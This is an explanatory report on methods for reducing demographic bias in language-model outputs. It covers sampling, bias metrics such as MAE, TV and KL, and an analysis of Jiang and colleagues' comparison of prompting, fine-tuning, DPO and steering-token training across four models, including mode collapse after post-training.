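# Prompting, fine-tuning and preference optimisation compared as ways to reduce demographic bias in language-model outputs

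## Output distributions, targets and how the gap is measured

A large language model generates text partly by chance, so the same request can produce different answers. Researchers who study demographic bias therefore often repeat a request, such as asking for the gender of a software developer a hundred times, and count how many answers describe each group. The resulting shares are the model's output distribution. Bias, in this sense, is the gap between the output distribution and a target distribution, the shares that somebody wants the answers to have. For example, 21% of software developers in the United States are women, but in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) got women in only 8% of answers from a model that they had not trained further.

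People can try to close such a gap by rewording the request or training the model further, each of which can be done in several ways. Judging these methods requires some understanding of how a model comes to give one answer rather than another.

### From probabilities to answers

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities,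 adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The choice of each token depends on the decoding settings. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same request always yields the same text. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally probable.

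When a question has two possible one-token answers, temperature τ raises the odds between them to the power 1/τ. If a model gives "male" 92% and "female" 8%, the odds are 11.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 132 to 1, and "female" drops below 1% of answers. At a temperature of 2 they become 3.4 to 1, and "female" rises to 23%. Greedy decoding would return "male" every time. Top-p, a common setting that keeps only the likeliest tokens up to a total probability p, would do the same at p = 0.9, because "male" alone exceeds that total.

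A skew in a hundred answers can thus come partly from the sampling settings, so a fair comparison of methods has to hold them constant. Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 with no truncation, so the sampled shares follow the model's own probabilities. Raising the temperature until the shares look right is a poor remedy, because it can never reverse which answer is more likely and it flattens every other word choice in the text too. Jurafsky and Martin note that even at a temperature of 1, rare and odd words together get enough probability to spoil some sentences.

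### How training sets the probabilities

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. On average, this loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "The professor said that" continues with "he" four times as often as with "she", a well-fitted model will favour "he" by about four to one. Jurafsky and Martin use a similar sentence to show how a model might learn to link professors with men.

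Written text does not necessarily reflect real demographics. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) compared the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with US labour data and found that it roughly followed the real gender and ethnic make-up of occupations. However, the output placed women in a smaller set of jobs than the data showed.

Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues training with the same loss on requests paired with suitable responses. In debiasing experiments, instruction fine-tuning (IFT) is this procedure with the answers mixed in the target proportions. Preference alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), use pairs of responses to the same request, one accepted and one rejected, to train the model to produce the accepted kind. Prompting changes only the text the model conditions on, not its weights. All of these are usually compared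 with the zero-shot baseline, which is the output of a model with no extra training when the request mentions no target.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that is added to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA. The matrices B and A share an inner dimension r (the rank) that is far smaller than the dimensions of W, and α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 8 means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and memory use by a factor of three.

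Whether the saving lowers quality depends on the amount of data. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets, and the debiasing datasets are small, at a few thousand examples. It also reports that LoRA's best learning rate (the size of each training step) was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A trained method can therefore look weak in a comparison merely because its steps were too small. Jiang and colleagues trained with a rank of 8, an α of 32 and a learning rate of one millionth, which is low for LoRA.

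### One response or many

Some bias is visible in a single response, such as an insult aimed at an ethnic group. A story about a male software developer is not objectionable by itself, so detecting that women never appear in that role requires counting over many responses. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, offers metrics for both kinds of bias. Its lexicon metrics detect hurtful words in the responses, while its distribution metrics count words associated with each group over a whole set of texts and compare the counts with a reference.

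A model can mention a group often enough and still portray it badly. For example, women might appear in half of a model's stories but always take orders from a man. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) found problems with both frequency and portrayal. Language models under-represented names from the Middle East, North Africa and the Pacific Islands in stories without a power difference between characters, and gave those names subordinate roles when the prompt introduced one. Correcting how often the names appeared would not have changed the roles they were given.

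The skew also doesn't always follow stereotypes. *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) compared stories by four models of that year with US labour statistics. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro made 95% to 100% of its construction workers and firefighters male and at most 5% of its nurses and receptionists, which exaggerates the real imbalance. But it also made only 1% of its software engineers male, against 80% in the statistics, and 6% of its chief executives, against 69%. Telling such a model to "show more women" would widen the gap for some occupations and narrow it for others, so someone has to specify the target share.

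### Real-world shares or even shares

Most work uses one of two targets. A real-world target takes each group's share from labour or population statistics, while an even target gives every group the same share.

In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) train models toward either equal or real-world shares and observe that the two targets reflect different ideas of bias. Computer scientists have mostly treated any departure from 50–50 as bias, while psychologists regard an association that matches the world as accurate. Shrestha and Srinivasan favour real-world shares where factual grounding matters, arguing that a model out of step with reality misleads its users and that equal shares would be undesirable in health applications, where risks differ by age and sex. The health example is the stronger part of the argument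 because users need to know the actual shares, whereas a single short story about an electrician can hardly misstate workforce statistics.

One argument for even shares is equal representation. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark for language models, counts a model as free of representation bias if its outputs mention the groups at equal rates. Even shares are a natural target for educational texts. Another argument is the concern that a model which mirrors today's workforce helps to keep it that way. *Seeing Is Believing?*, a comparison of AI images of medical specialists with the UK trainee workforce, describes how people who often see one gender in a role come to associate the role with that gender, and how students may draw conclusions about which careers suit them.

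*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closest to testing this. In one experiment, a hundred participants repeatedly picked, from six faces, the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men, and did the task again. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

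That experiment is decent evidence that skewed output shifts people's judgement. It is weaker evidence against real-world targets, because Stable Diffusion's pictures exaggerated reality. Men of all races are only 44.3% of US financial managers, so the pictures would have failed under either target. In another experiment in the same paper, an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates of dot motion more accurate. Whether output that matches the real world entrenches inequality is a reasonable question, and it remains open.

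Each target also involves further choices. Real-world shares depend on the country, year and statistical office chosen. The US figures come from a monthly household survey in which people report their own gender and occupation, as *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) explains, and *Bias Out-of-the-Box* points out that official statistics miss domestic work and have no figures for informal jobs. An even target across the five US racial categories that Jiang and colleagues use assigns a fifth of all workers to Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, far above their share of the population, so it looks less neutral than an even split between two genders. The reference can also come from the input text, as in *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), which compares the groups in a summary with those in the original article.

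The choice of target can change the verdict on a model. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) scored ten older models by the percentage of occupations on which they matched each of two standards, a near-even gender split and census data. On US occupations, the larger BERT model scored 12.5% against the near-even standard and 48.9% against the census. RoBERTa, a related model, scored under 1% and 42.8%. All of RoBERTa's census matches were on occupations dominated by women, and the model leaned female on nearly every occupation, so its higher score is weak evidence that it reflects the actual workforce.

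Jiang and colleagues leave the choice of target to the application, which seems right. This has a practical drawback for the training methods, because fine-tuning builds one target into the weights, whereas a prompt can specify a new one with every request.

### Three measures of the gap

Take the software developers again, with a target of 79% men and 21% women and an observed output of 92% and 8%.

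Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between observed and target share over the groups:

MAE = (|0.92 − 0.79| + |0.08 − 0.21|) / 2 = (0.13 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.13

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the same gaps, whatever the number of groups:

TV = (0.13 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.13

Total variation distance (TV) equals mean absolute error (MAE) times k/2, where k is the number of groups. The two are therefore equal for two groups, but TV is 1.5 times MAE for three groups and 2.5 times for five. A TV from one paper can be compared directly with an MAE from another only when both cover two groups.

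Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weights the logarithm of the ratio between target and observed share by the target share:

KL = 0.79 × ln(0.79/0.92) + 0.21 × ln(0.21/0.08) ≈ −0.120 + 0.203 ≈ 0.08

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal, and swapping target and observed changes the result to about 0.06. Shrestha and Srinivasan add a factor of one half, so their formula would give 0.04 for the original order. KL divergence rises sharply when a group nearly vanishes. If the model never answered "female", MAE would rise only to 0.21, while KL divergence would be infinite. This makes KL divergence awkward for scoring a hundred sampled answers, where a small group can easily be missing. It suits training better because it is then applied to the model's own probabilities, which softmax never makes exactly zero.

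Correlation is a riskier option because it can miss exaggerated imbalances. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) correlates a model's probability of a female pronoun with the share of women in each occupation and treats a value of 1 as a perfect reflection of employment statistics. But if three occupations are 20%, 50% and 80% female and the model's shares are 5%, 50% and 95%, the correlation is exactly 1 even though the model exaggerates both imbalances by 15 points. The MAE would be 0.10.

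None of these measures accounts for any order among the categories. With MAE, replacing "positive" with "negative" adds no more error than replacing it with "neutral". For answers on a scale, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore replaces TV with the Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far along the scale answers are misplaced.

### What a bad score and a perfect score look like

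An MAE of 0.3 means little without knowing what the worst plausible model and the best possible one would get.

The worst plausible case is collapse, in which the model gives the same answer nearly every time although the target calls for a mix. An even target gives each of k groups a share of 1/k. A fully collapsed model overshoots on one group by 1 − 1/k and undershoots on each of the other k − 1 groups by 1/k. The gaps add up to 2(k − 1)/k, and dividing by k gives an MAE of 2(k − 1)/k². The TV is (k − 1)/k, the same upper bound that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gives for its measure.

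| Groups in an even target | MAE at total collapse | TV at total collapse | MAE of a perfect sampler, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.667 | about 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.80 | about 0.032 |

An MAE of 0.32 means total failure on a five-way question about race, but an 82 to 18 split on a two-way question about gender. Papers sometimes average race and gender scores in one column, which obscures the difference.

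Real-world targets make collapse much harder to spot, because a model that always names the majority gender gets an MAE equal to the minority's share. That is 0.21 for software developers and 0.04 for US construction and extraction jobs, which are about 96% male. A model that never produces a woman in construction jobs can therefore get an excellent score.

The last column of the table is the sampling floor, the error that remains because the number of draws is finite. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the number of heads has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, or 0.05 as a share. The average distance from the middle of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the floor for an even target is about 0.04. The same calculation gives about 0.03 for the 79–21 target. Averaging over many occupations makes the figure more stable but does not lower it, because absolute gaps cannot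 cancel out. Halving the floor takes four times as many draws. An MAE of 0.05 on an even gender target is therefore close to perfect, and a difference of 0.01 between two methods is probably not worth explaining.

The calculation assumes independent draws with the same probabilities, but Jiang and colleagues sent 100 differently worded prompts per occupation. A model could in principle always answer "male" to half of the wordings and "female" to the other half, and get an MAE of zero. *VIBE* (2026), which tests whether a speaker's voice changes what audio models write, estimates chance variation directly from the data. It shuffles the speakers among demographic groups 10,000 times, recomputes its TV-based score after each shuffle and checks whether the real score is larger than chance would produce.

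### What two genders leave out

Nearly all of these gender figures use only two categories. The US survey and the censuses that Touileb and colleagues use record only men and women, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they simplify for clarity. A 50–50 target therefore gives non-binary people a share of zero, and a model that never mentions them can score perfectly. In practice, models rarely mention them. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) examined the pronouns that 22 models used for workers in neutral prompts. None produced a neopronoun such as "xe" unprompted, and all underused "they".

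A distribution with two categories also has no place for answers that name no gender. For example, 100 requests might return 55 men, 5 women and 40 replies saying that a software developer can be anyone. Excluding those 40 replies gives an output distribution of 92% men and 8% women, with the same MAE of 0.13 as a model that named a gender every time in the same proportions.

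## A direct comparison of the methods on four models

A fair ranking requires testing all the methods on the same models, with the same questions and measure. Jiang and colleagues did this in the paper that reported the software-developer figures. It appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They ran 24 tests, using six datasets on each of four models. Instruction fine-tuning (IFT) lowered the error in 20 of them. Prompts that stated the target raised the error more often than they lowered it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) had the highest average error on three of the four models, and it produced a single gender for each occupation whenever the target was an even split.

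### The questions and the models

The experiment covers 25 occupations with UK statistics and 14 with US statistics. The basic request about gender was "What is the gender of the [occupation]?", which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rephrased 100 ways for each occupation. One answer per wording gives 2,500 test answers for the UK occupations and 1,400 for the US ones. Similar requests covered the worker's racial background, with five possible groups, and mood, with three options (positive, neutral or negative). Mood (the "sentiment" dataset) is not a demographic trait, but it tests the same skill.

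Gender has a real-world and an even target for each country, which gives four datasets. Race and sentiment use only the US occupations and an even target.

Nobody can know the gender of an unnamed software developer, so a sensible reply might be that the question has no answer. These requests measure what the model guesses when a user insists on an answer. They are a clean test of whether a method can control proportions, but they don't closely resemble ordinary use. When the same models wrote stories, no method had a clear lead on gender.

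The four models are two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1 and 8 billion. All date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

### What each method received

- No intervention (zero-shot): the question alone.
- Implicit prompt: the question and a request to follow real-world statistics, without any numbers. This makes sense only for the two datasets with a real-world target.
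- Explicit prompt: the question and the target percentages.
- IFT: example answers in the target proportions. For the real-world US target, about 21 in every 100 answers about software developers should be "female".
- DPO: pairs of accepted and rejected answers.
- Steering-token training, the paper's own method: the model first writes a token that fixes which group the answer will describe, and training moves the probabilities of that token toward the target.

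The three training methods used the same number of questions (2,500 for the UK and 1,400 for the US) and the same settings, including the low-rank adaptation rank and learning rate. Each method needed a separate model for every dataset, for a total of 72 trained models.

The training and test questions cover the same occupations, so a model could score well by memorising 25 proportions. But a separate test on new occupations suggests that the trained models learned somewhat more than that.

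### The scores

The table shows the MAE for every test. The top two rows show the scores for total collapse and for a perfect sampler (100 draws).

| Model | Method | Gender UK, real | Gender UK, even | Gender US, real | Gender US, even | Race, even | Sentiment, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Total collapse | varies | 0.500 | varies | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.444 |
| Any | Perfect sampler | up to 0.04 | 0.040 | up to 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
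| Qwen2.5-7B | Zero-shot | 0.132 | 0.308 | 0.130 | 0.306 | 0.319 | 0.405 |
| | Implicit prompt | 0.260 | – | 0.195 | – | – | – |
| | Explicit prompt | 0.209 | 0.331 | 0.231 | 0.409 | 0.240 | 0.444 |
| | IFT | 0.144 | 0.080 | 0.247 | 0.051 | 0.123 | 0.162 |
| | DPO | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.364 |
| | Steering token | 0.093 | 0.046 | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.111 | 0.114 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Zero-shot | 0.176 | 0.252 | 0.159 | 0.300 | 0.255 | 0.287 |
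| | Implicit prompt | 0.355 | – | 0.178 | – | – | – |
| | Explicit prompt | 0.127 | 0.324 | 0.151 | 0.220 | 0.216 | 0.443 |
| | IFT | 0.122 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.099 |
| | DPO | 0.215 | 0.500 | 0.242 | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.270 |
| | Steering token | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.158 | 0.054 | 0.072 | 0.075 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zero-shot | 0.146 | 0.342 | 0.131 | 0.356 | 0.196 | 0.159 |
| | Implicit prompt | 0.284 | – | 0.212 | – | – | – |
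| | Explicit prompt | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.229 | 0.237 | 0.177 | 0.435 |
| | IFT | 0.129 | 0.052 | 0.147 | 0.049 | 0.172 | 0.236 |
| | DPO | 0.178 | 0.500 | 0.147 | 0.500 | 0.227 | 0.394 |
| | Steering token | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.108 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.199 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Zero-shot | 0.330 | 0.320 | 0.305 | 0.269 | 0.185 | 0.269 |
| | Implicit prompt | 0.377 | – | 0.325 | – | – | – |
| | Explicit prompt | 0.390 | 0.368 | 0.310 | 0.338 | 0.168 | 0.341 |
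| | IFT | 0.119 | 0.072 | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.231 |
| | DPO | 0.147 | 0.500 | 0.176 | 0.500 | 0.203 | 0.314 |
| | Steering token | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.093 | 0.182 |

Without any intervention, three of the models are much closer to the real workforce than to an even split. Llama-3.2-1B is the exception, with errors of about 0.3 against both targets.

### Where the models collapsed

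DPO scores exactly 0.500 on all eight even gender tests, and the score does not vary between occupations. This means all 100 answers for each occupation named the same gender. MAE is the same whether that gender is male or female, so the score could come from a model that calls every electrician a man and every nurse a woman, or from one that calls everybody a man.

The collapse was partial when there were more than two options. DPO's race scores ranged from 0.175 to 0.264, whereas total collapse would give 0.320. Compared with no intervention, DPO improved race and sentiment scores on both Qwen models and worsened them on both Llama models.

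Measured against real-world targets on the US occupations, Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.147 after DPO, only slightly worse than its zero-shot 0.131. The model may still have collapsed to producing only one gender in most occupations, because scores against real-world targets don't always reveal collapse.

The explicit prompts failed most clearly on sentiment. Three of the four models scored between 0.435 and 0.444, where 0.444 means that every answer had the same sentiment. When the prompt gave Llama-3.1-8B no target, no sentiment made up more than about 57% of its answers on average, but when the prompt asked for an even three-way split, one sentiment made up nearly 99%.

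Race is the only dataset on which the explicit prompt helped every model, but even that improvement can be misleading. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 0.319, which means it named one race almost every time, to 0.240. A model that names only two of the five groups scores exactly 0.240, provided each gets at least a fifth of the answers. The score was also identical for all 14 occupations. The model most likely switched from naming one race to naming two, and never named the other three.

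The explicit prompt lowered the error in nine of the 24 tests and raised it in 15. The implicit prompt, which asks for real-world statistics, raised it in all eight tests where it applies. The overall averages are not directly comparable, because the implicit prompt's average covers two datasets and the others cover six. For Qwen2.5-7B, the implicit prompt averages 0.23, while zero-shot averages 0.13 on the same two datasets. The implicit prompt appears to help only when compared with the zero-shot average over all six datasets, which is 0.27.

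### Where fine-tuning worked

Averaging the four models by type of target makes the differences between the training methods easier to see.

| Method | Gender, real | Gender, even | Race, even | Sentiment, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Implicit prompt | 0.27 | – | – | – |
| Explicit prompt | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| IFT | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
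| DPO | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Steering token | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Plain IFT does as well as the more elaborate steering-token method on even gender targets. Each method does better on four of the eight tests, and their averages are 0.068 and 0.069. IFT's best results come from Llama-3.1-8B, with 0.052 on the UK occupations and 0.049 on the US ones, compared with 0.076 and 0.091 for the steering-token method.

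Those IFT scores are nearly as low as 100 draws allow, so a better method could hardly improve on them. A fair coin would have an average error of 0.040, with a standard deviation of 0.030 across occupations. The fine-tuned Llama's errors had standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.035. With only 14 US occupations, a fair coin could easily average 0.049 by chance, so the model's score on that dataset is indistinguishable from a fair coin's.

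IFT did much worse on real-world targets. It lowered the error in five of the eight tests, in one of them by just 0.006, and raised it in three. On the US occupations, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's error from 0.130 before training to 0.247. A plausible reason is that an even target requires the same proportion for every occupation, while a real-world target requires a different one for each. The steering-token method did better, though much of its lead comes from two tests, the US occupations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Without those two, its average error on real-world gender targets is 0.11 and IFT's is 0.14.

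For software developers, the target share of women was 21%, but the share in the answers fell from 8% without training to 2% after IFT and to zero after DPO. Both kinds of training moved the model away from the target it was meant to learn. Jiang and colleagues do not name the model when they discuss these percentages, but it is probably Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, the two covered by the appendix that extends the comparison. This is one occupation on one model, chosen as an illustration, and the full table is better evidence.

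### Sampled answers and internal probabilities

Jiang and colleagues also checked the gender results without sampling. They took the softmax probabilities of "Male" and "Female" at the first generated token and compared them with the target for the zero-shot, IFT and steering-token models.

They describe the two kinds of measurement as consistent, which holds for some averages but often not for single datasets. Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B has an average error of 0.23 measured by its internal probabilities and 0.22 measured by its answers. On the UK occupations with an even target, however, the internal error is 0.11 and the sampled error is 0.308. On the US occupations with a real-world target, the internal error is the larger one, at 0.30 compared with a sampled error of 0.130.

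At a temperature of 1, the two should nearly agree. The mismatch may arise because many answers do not open with the gender. A reply that starts "The software developer is" gives the gender several tokens later, so the first-token measurement misses it.

The ranking depends on the measurement used. For Llama-3.1-8B, the steering-token method has a much lower average error on gender than IFT when measured by internal probabilities (0.06 against 0.13), but the two are nearly equal in the sampled answers (0.097 and 0.094). The sampled scores should count for more because users see the answers.

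### How far to trust the ranking

The training methods shared one learning rate, which may have suited some of them better than others. DPO also has a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its reference model. In *Responsible NLP Checklist*, the form ACL authors fill in, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) answer the question about searching for the best settings by pointing to the paper's single list of settings. There is no sign that they tuned each method separately.

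This matters most for DPO, where a different setting might have stopped the training before every answer was the same. It matters less for IFT's failure on real-world targets, because steps that were too small would have left Qwen2.5-7B near its zero-shot score rather than moving it from 0.130 to 0.247.

A second weakness is that Jiang and colleagues apparently trained each model once. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so repeating it with a different random seed would give a somewhat different score. In the checklist's item on error bars, they cite the spread across occupations and bootstrapping, which redraws the 100 answers per occupation many times to see how much the score changes. Neither measures differences between training runs. The paper also shows variation over five runs in a test of decoding settings, but those runs probably repeat only the sampling,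 not the training.

Another of the paper's experiments gives a rough idea of the missing variation. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with three pairs of steering tokens: "0" and "1", "man" and "woman", and "he" and "she". The paper treats the choice of pair as arbitrary and the differences in scores as ordinary noise. The scores differed by at most 0.010 on three gender datasets, but ranged from 0.136 to 0.168 on the real-world US target.

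Gaps of about 0.03 between methods are therefore weak evidence. By that standard, the steering-token method clearly beats IFT in ten of the 24 tests, and IFT clearly wins in one (Llama-3.1-8B on the even US target). The other 13 are too close to call. DPO's collapse and the failure of explicit prompts on sentiment are far too large to be explained by such noise.

The bootstrap intervals tend to be too high when a model is already near its target. Redrawing answers adds a second round of random variation, and because the scores use absolute gaps, variations in opposite directions don't cancel. This would explain why the steering-token method's score of 0.046 on Qwen2.5-7B has an interval from 0.04 to 0.08, nearly all of it above the estimate.

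At least one interval is wrong. For DPO on race with Llama-3.1-8B, the paper gives an error of 0.227 but an interval of 0.26 to 0.29, which doesn't contain that error. DPO has the worst race score on that model by either number. The spread of 0.143 for IFT on Qwen2.5-7B with the even US target also looks like a misprint. With an average error of 0.051, a spread that large would require all the error to come from one or two occupations and the rest to split exactly 50–50.

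### The statistics behind the real-world targets

Jiang and colleagues date their UK source to 2023, but the file they link to is the headline report of the UK Commission for Employment and Skills' *Working futures 2014-2024* (2016), which projects the UK labour market forward from 2014. Its main occupational chart has 25 groups, the same number as the UK occupations in the experiment, but it shows projected growth rates for men's and women's jobs in each group, not the share of jobs women hold. The report breaks employment down by gender only for six broad sectors, so the occupational targets must come from the more detailed data behind it or from another source.

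An outdated target puts the zero-shot model and the implicit prompt at a disadvantage, because they rely on what the model has learned about the workforce, while explicit prompts and training supply the target numbers. The effect is probably small. If every UK share had moved by five percentage points since the data were collected, that could account for at most 0.05 of any error, and the implicit prompt's errors on the UK occupations range from 0.26 to 0.38.

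The paper's US figure is better supported. A fact sheet from the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026) reports that women make up 20.5% of full-time software developers, which agrees with the paper's 21%. The fact sheet takes its data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics table *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers by detailed occupation*, which leaves out part-time and self-employed workers.

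In occupations with many part-time jobs, this can shift the target considerably. In British trade, accommodation and transport, for example, women held 46% of all jobs but only about 37% of full-time ones, according to the UK Commission for Employment and Skills report. If a US occupation had the same gap, a model that gave the true share of women among all its workers would get an error of 0.09.

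## Prompting with no target, an implied target and a stated target

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, prompts that stated the target percentages raised the error more often than they lowered it, even though they contained all the information the model needed. This is mainly because chat models tend to give the same answer every time they get the same request. Including percentages in the prompt can change that answer, but it rarely produces a mix of answers.

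### Where the zero-shot skew comes from

Most developers release only the finished model, so it is hard to tell which stage of training produced a skew. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the intermediate versions of its OLMo models. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares four versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights: the pretrained base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model after DPO, and the final model. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

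Each version wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompt specified the occupation and whether the person had attended university, and left the model to fill in details such as name and gender. A second language model labelled the main character's gender in each of the 9,600 stories.

The base model already described women more often than expected from US labour statistics in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the 15 came. Post-training, the stages after pretraining, increased this skew. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. If women made up 20% of the base model's characters in an occupation, these ratios would raise their share to 37% after SFT and 44% after RLVR.

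There is good evidence that the skew starts in pretraining, but weaker evidence that every later stage adds to it. The base model was given the opening of a text to continue, because base models don't reliably follow instructions. Part of the first jump may come from that difference in prompts. The 95% confidence intervals also overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11 after SFT, 2.14 to 4.62 after RLVR), so the rise after SFT could be due to chance.

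The stereotypes persisted despite all of this. With the four versions pooled, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for secretaries as for artists, and the odds for carpenters were less than a hundredth of those for artists.

The SFT data do not easily explain the skew. Female words such as "she" and "mother" occur 7.7% more often than male ones in the 2.1 million training examples, far too small a difference to double the odds. Most of the 15 occupations appear more often with men than with women. Balancing the word counts would therefore probably not have removed the skew.

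OLMo 3 leans female in its stories, whereas the model Jiang and colleagues tested answered "female" only 8% of the time when asked about software developers. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and the requests both differ, but they do mean there is no way to know the direction of a zero-shot skew without measuring it.

### One answer in 200 calls

A model that never varies its answer has a different problem from one whose answers are skewed by a few points. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this lack of variation in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, using neutral options to rule out effects of stereotypes or politeness. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 200 times at a temperature of 1 to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. All 200 answers were A. When they swapped the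 percentages, all 200 were B.

Another request was to answer 1 half the time and 5 the other half, but never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 every time, which avoided the middle numbers but did not produce the even split.

Stating the target made the answers less varied. With no target in the prompt, A's logit exceeded B's by 6.5, which corresponds to odds of about 665 to 1. With the 70–30 instruction, the gap grew to 14.75, or about 2.5 million to 1.

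Odds of 7 to 3 need a gap of ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Temperature divides the gap, so reducing it from 14.75 to 0.85 would require a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,600 to 1. At 17, most answers would be neither A nor B, because the thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary would together be more likely.

Not every gap was that large. For a 50–30–20 target it was 3.75, but GPT-4o still gave the same answer in 98% of calls.

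The problem also appears with no target. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model returned 37 in 52% of calls.

### The arithmetic for a 79–21 target

Suppose a prompt states that 79% of software developers are men and 21% are women, and the model answers "male" every time. Its MAE is 0.21, the target share for women, compared with 0.13 for the zero-shot answers. The prompt has raised the error by 0.08, even though the model correctly favoured the majority.

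More generally, if the minority's target share is m, a zero-shot model that names the minority in a share s of its answers has an error of |s − m|, while a collapsed model has an error of m. The zero-shot error is smaller whenever s is between 0 and 2m. For software developers, any zero-shot share of women between 0 and 42% gives a smaller error than collapsing onto "male" does. With an even target, a zero-shot model's error can't be larger than a collapsed model's.

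Explicit prompts sometimes lower the error, and one reason is probably that stating the target helps when the model favours the wrong group. Gemini 1.5 Pro made 1% of its software engineers male, compared with 80% in the statistics, which is an error of 0.79. Answering "male" every time would have cut the error to 0.20.

Always naming the majority group is sensible if each answer is judged on its own. If a user wants the model to guess a real developer's gender, "male" is right 79% of the time, while answering in the target proportions would be right only about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²). Training that rewards a single best answer therefore favours collapse onto the majority answer, as Jang and colleagues point out.

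### Post-training removes the variety

To find out when the variety disappears, Jang and colleagues averaged the total variation distance (TV) over five stated targets: a fair coin, a 70–30 split and three distributions over five options. A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 with 200 calls, and a model that always gave the most likely answer would average 0.54.

All three chat models compared with their own base models did worse after post-training. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54, which is total collapse, for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models were not good samplers either, with errors about five times that of a perfect sampler.

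The error of OLMo-2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, rose at each training stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. DPO and RLVR do not fully explain the higher error after post-training, because the Mistral model, according to public descriptions, had only supervised fine-tuning. The OLMo-2 figures also do not show how much each stage would raise the error on its own, since each stage started from the model produced by the previous one.

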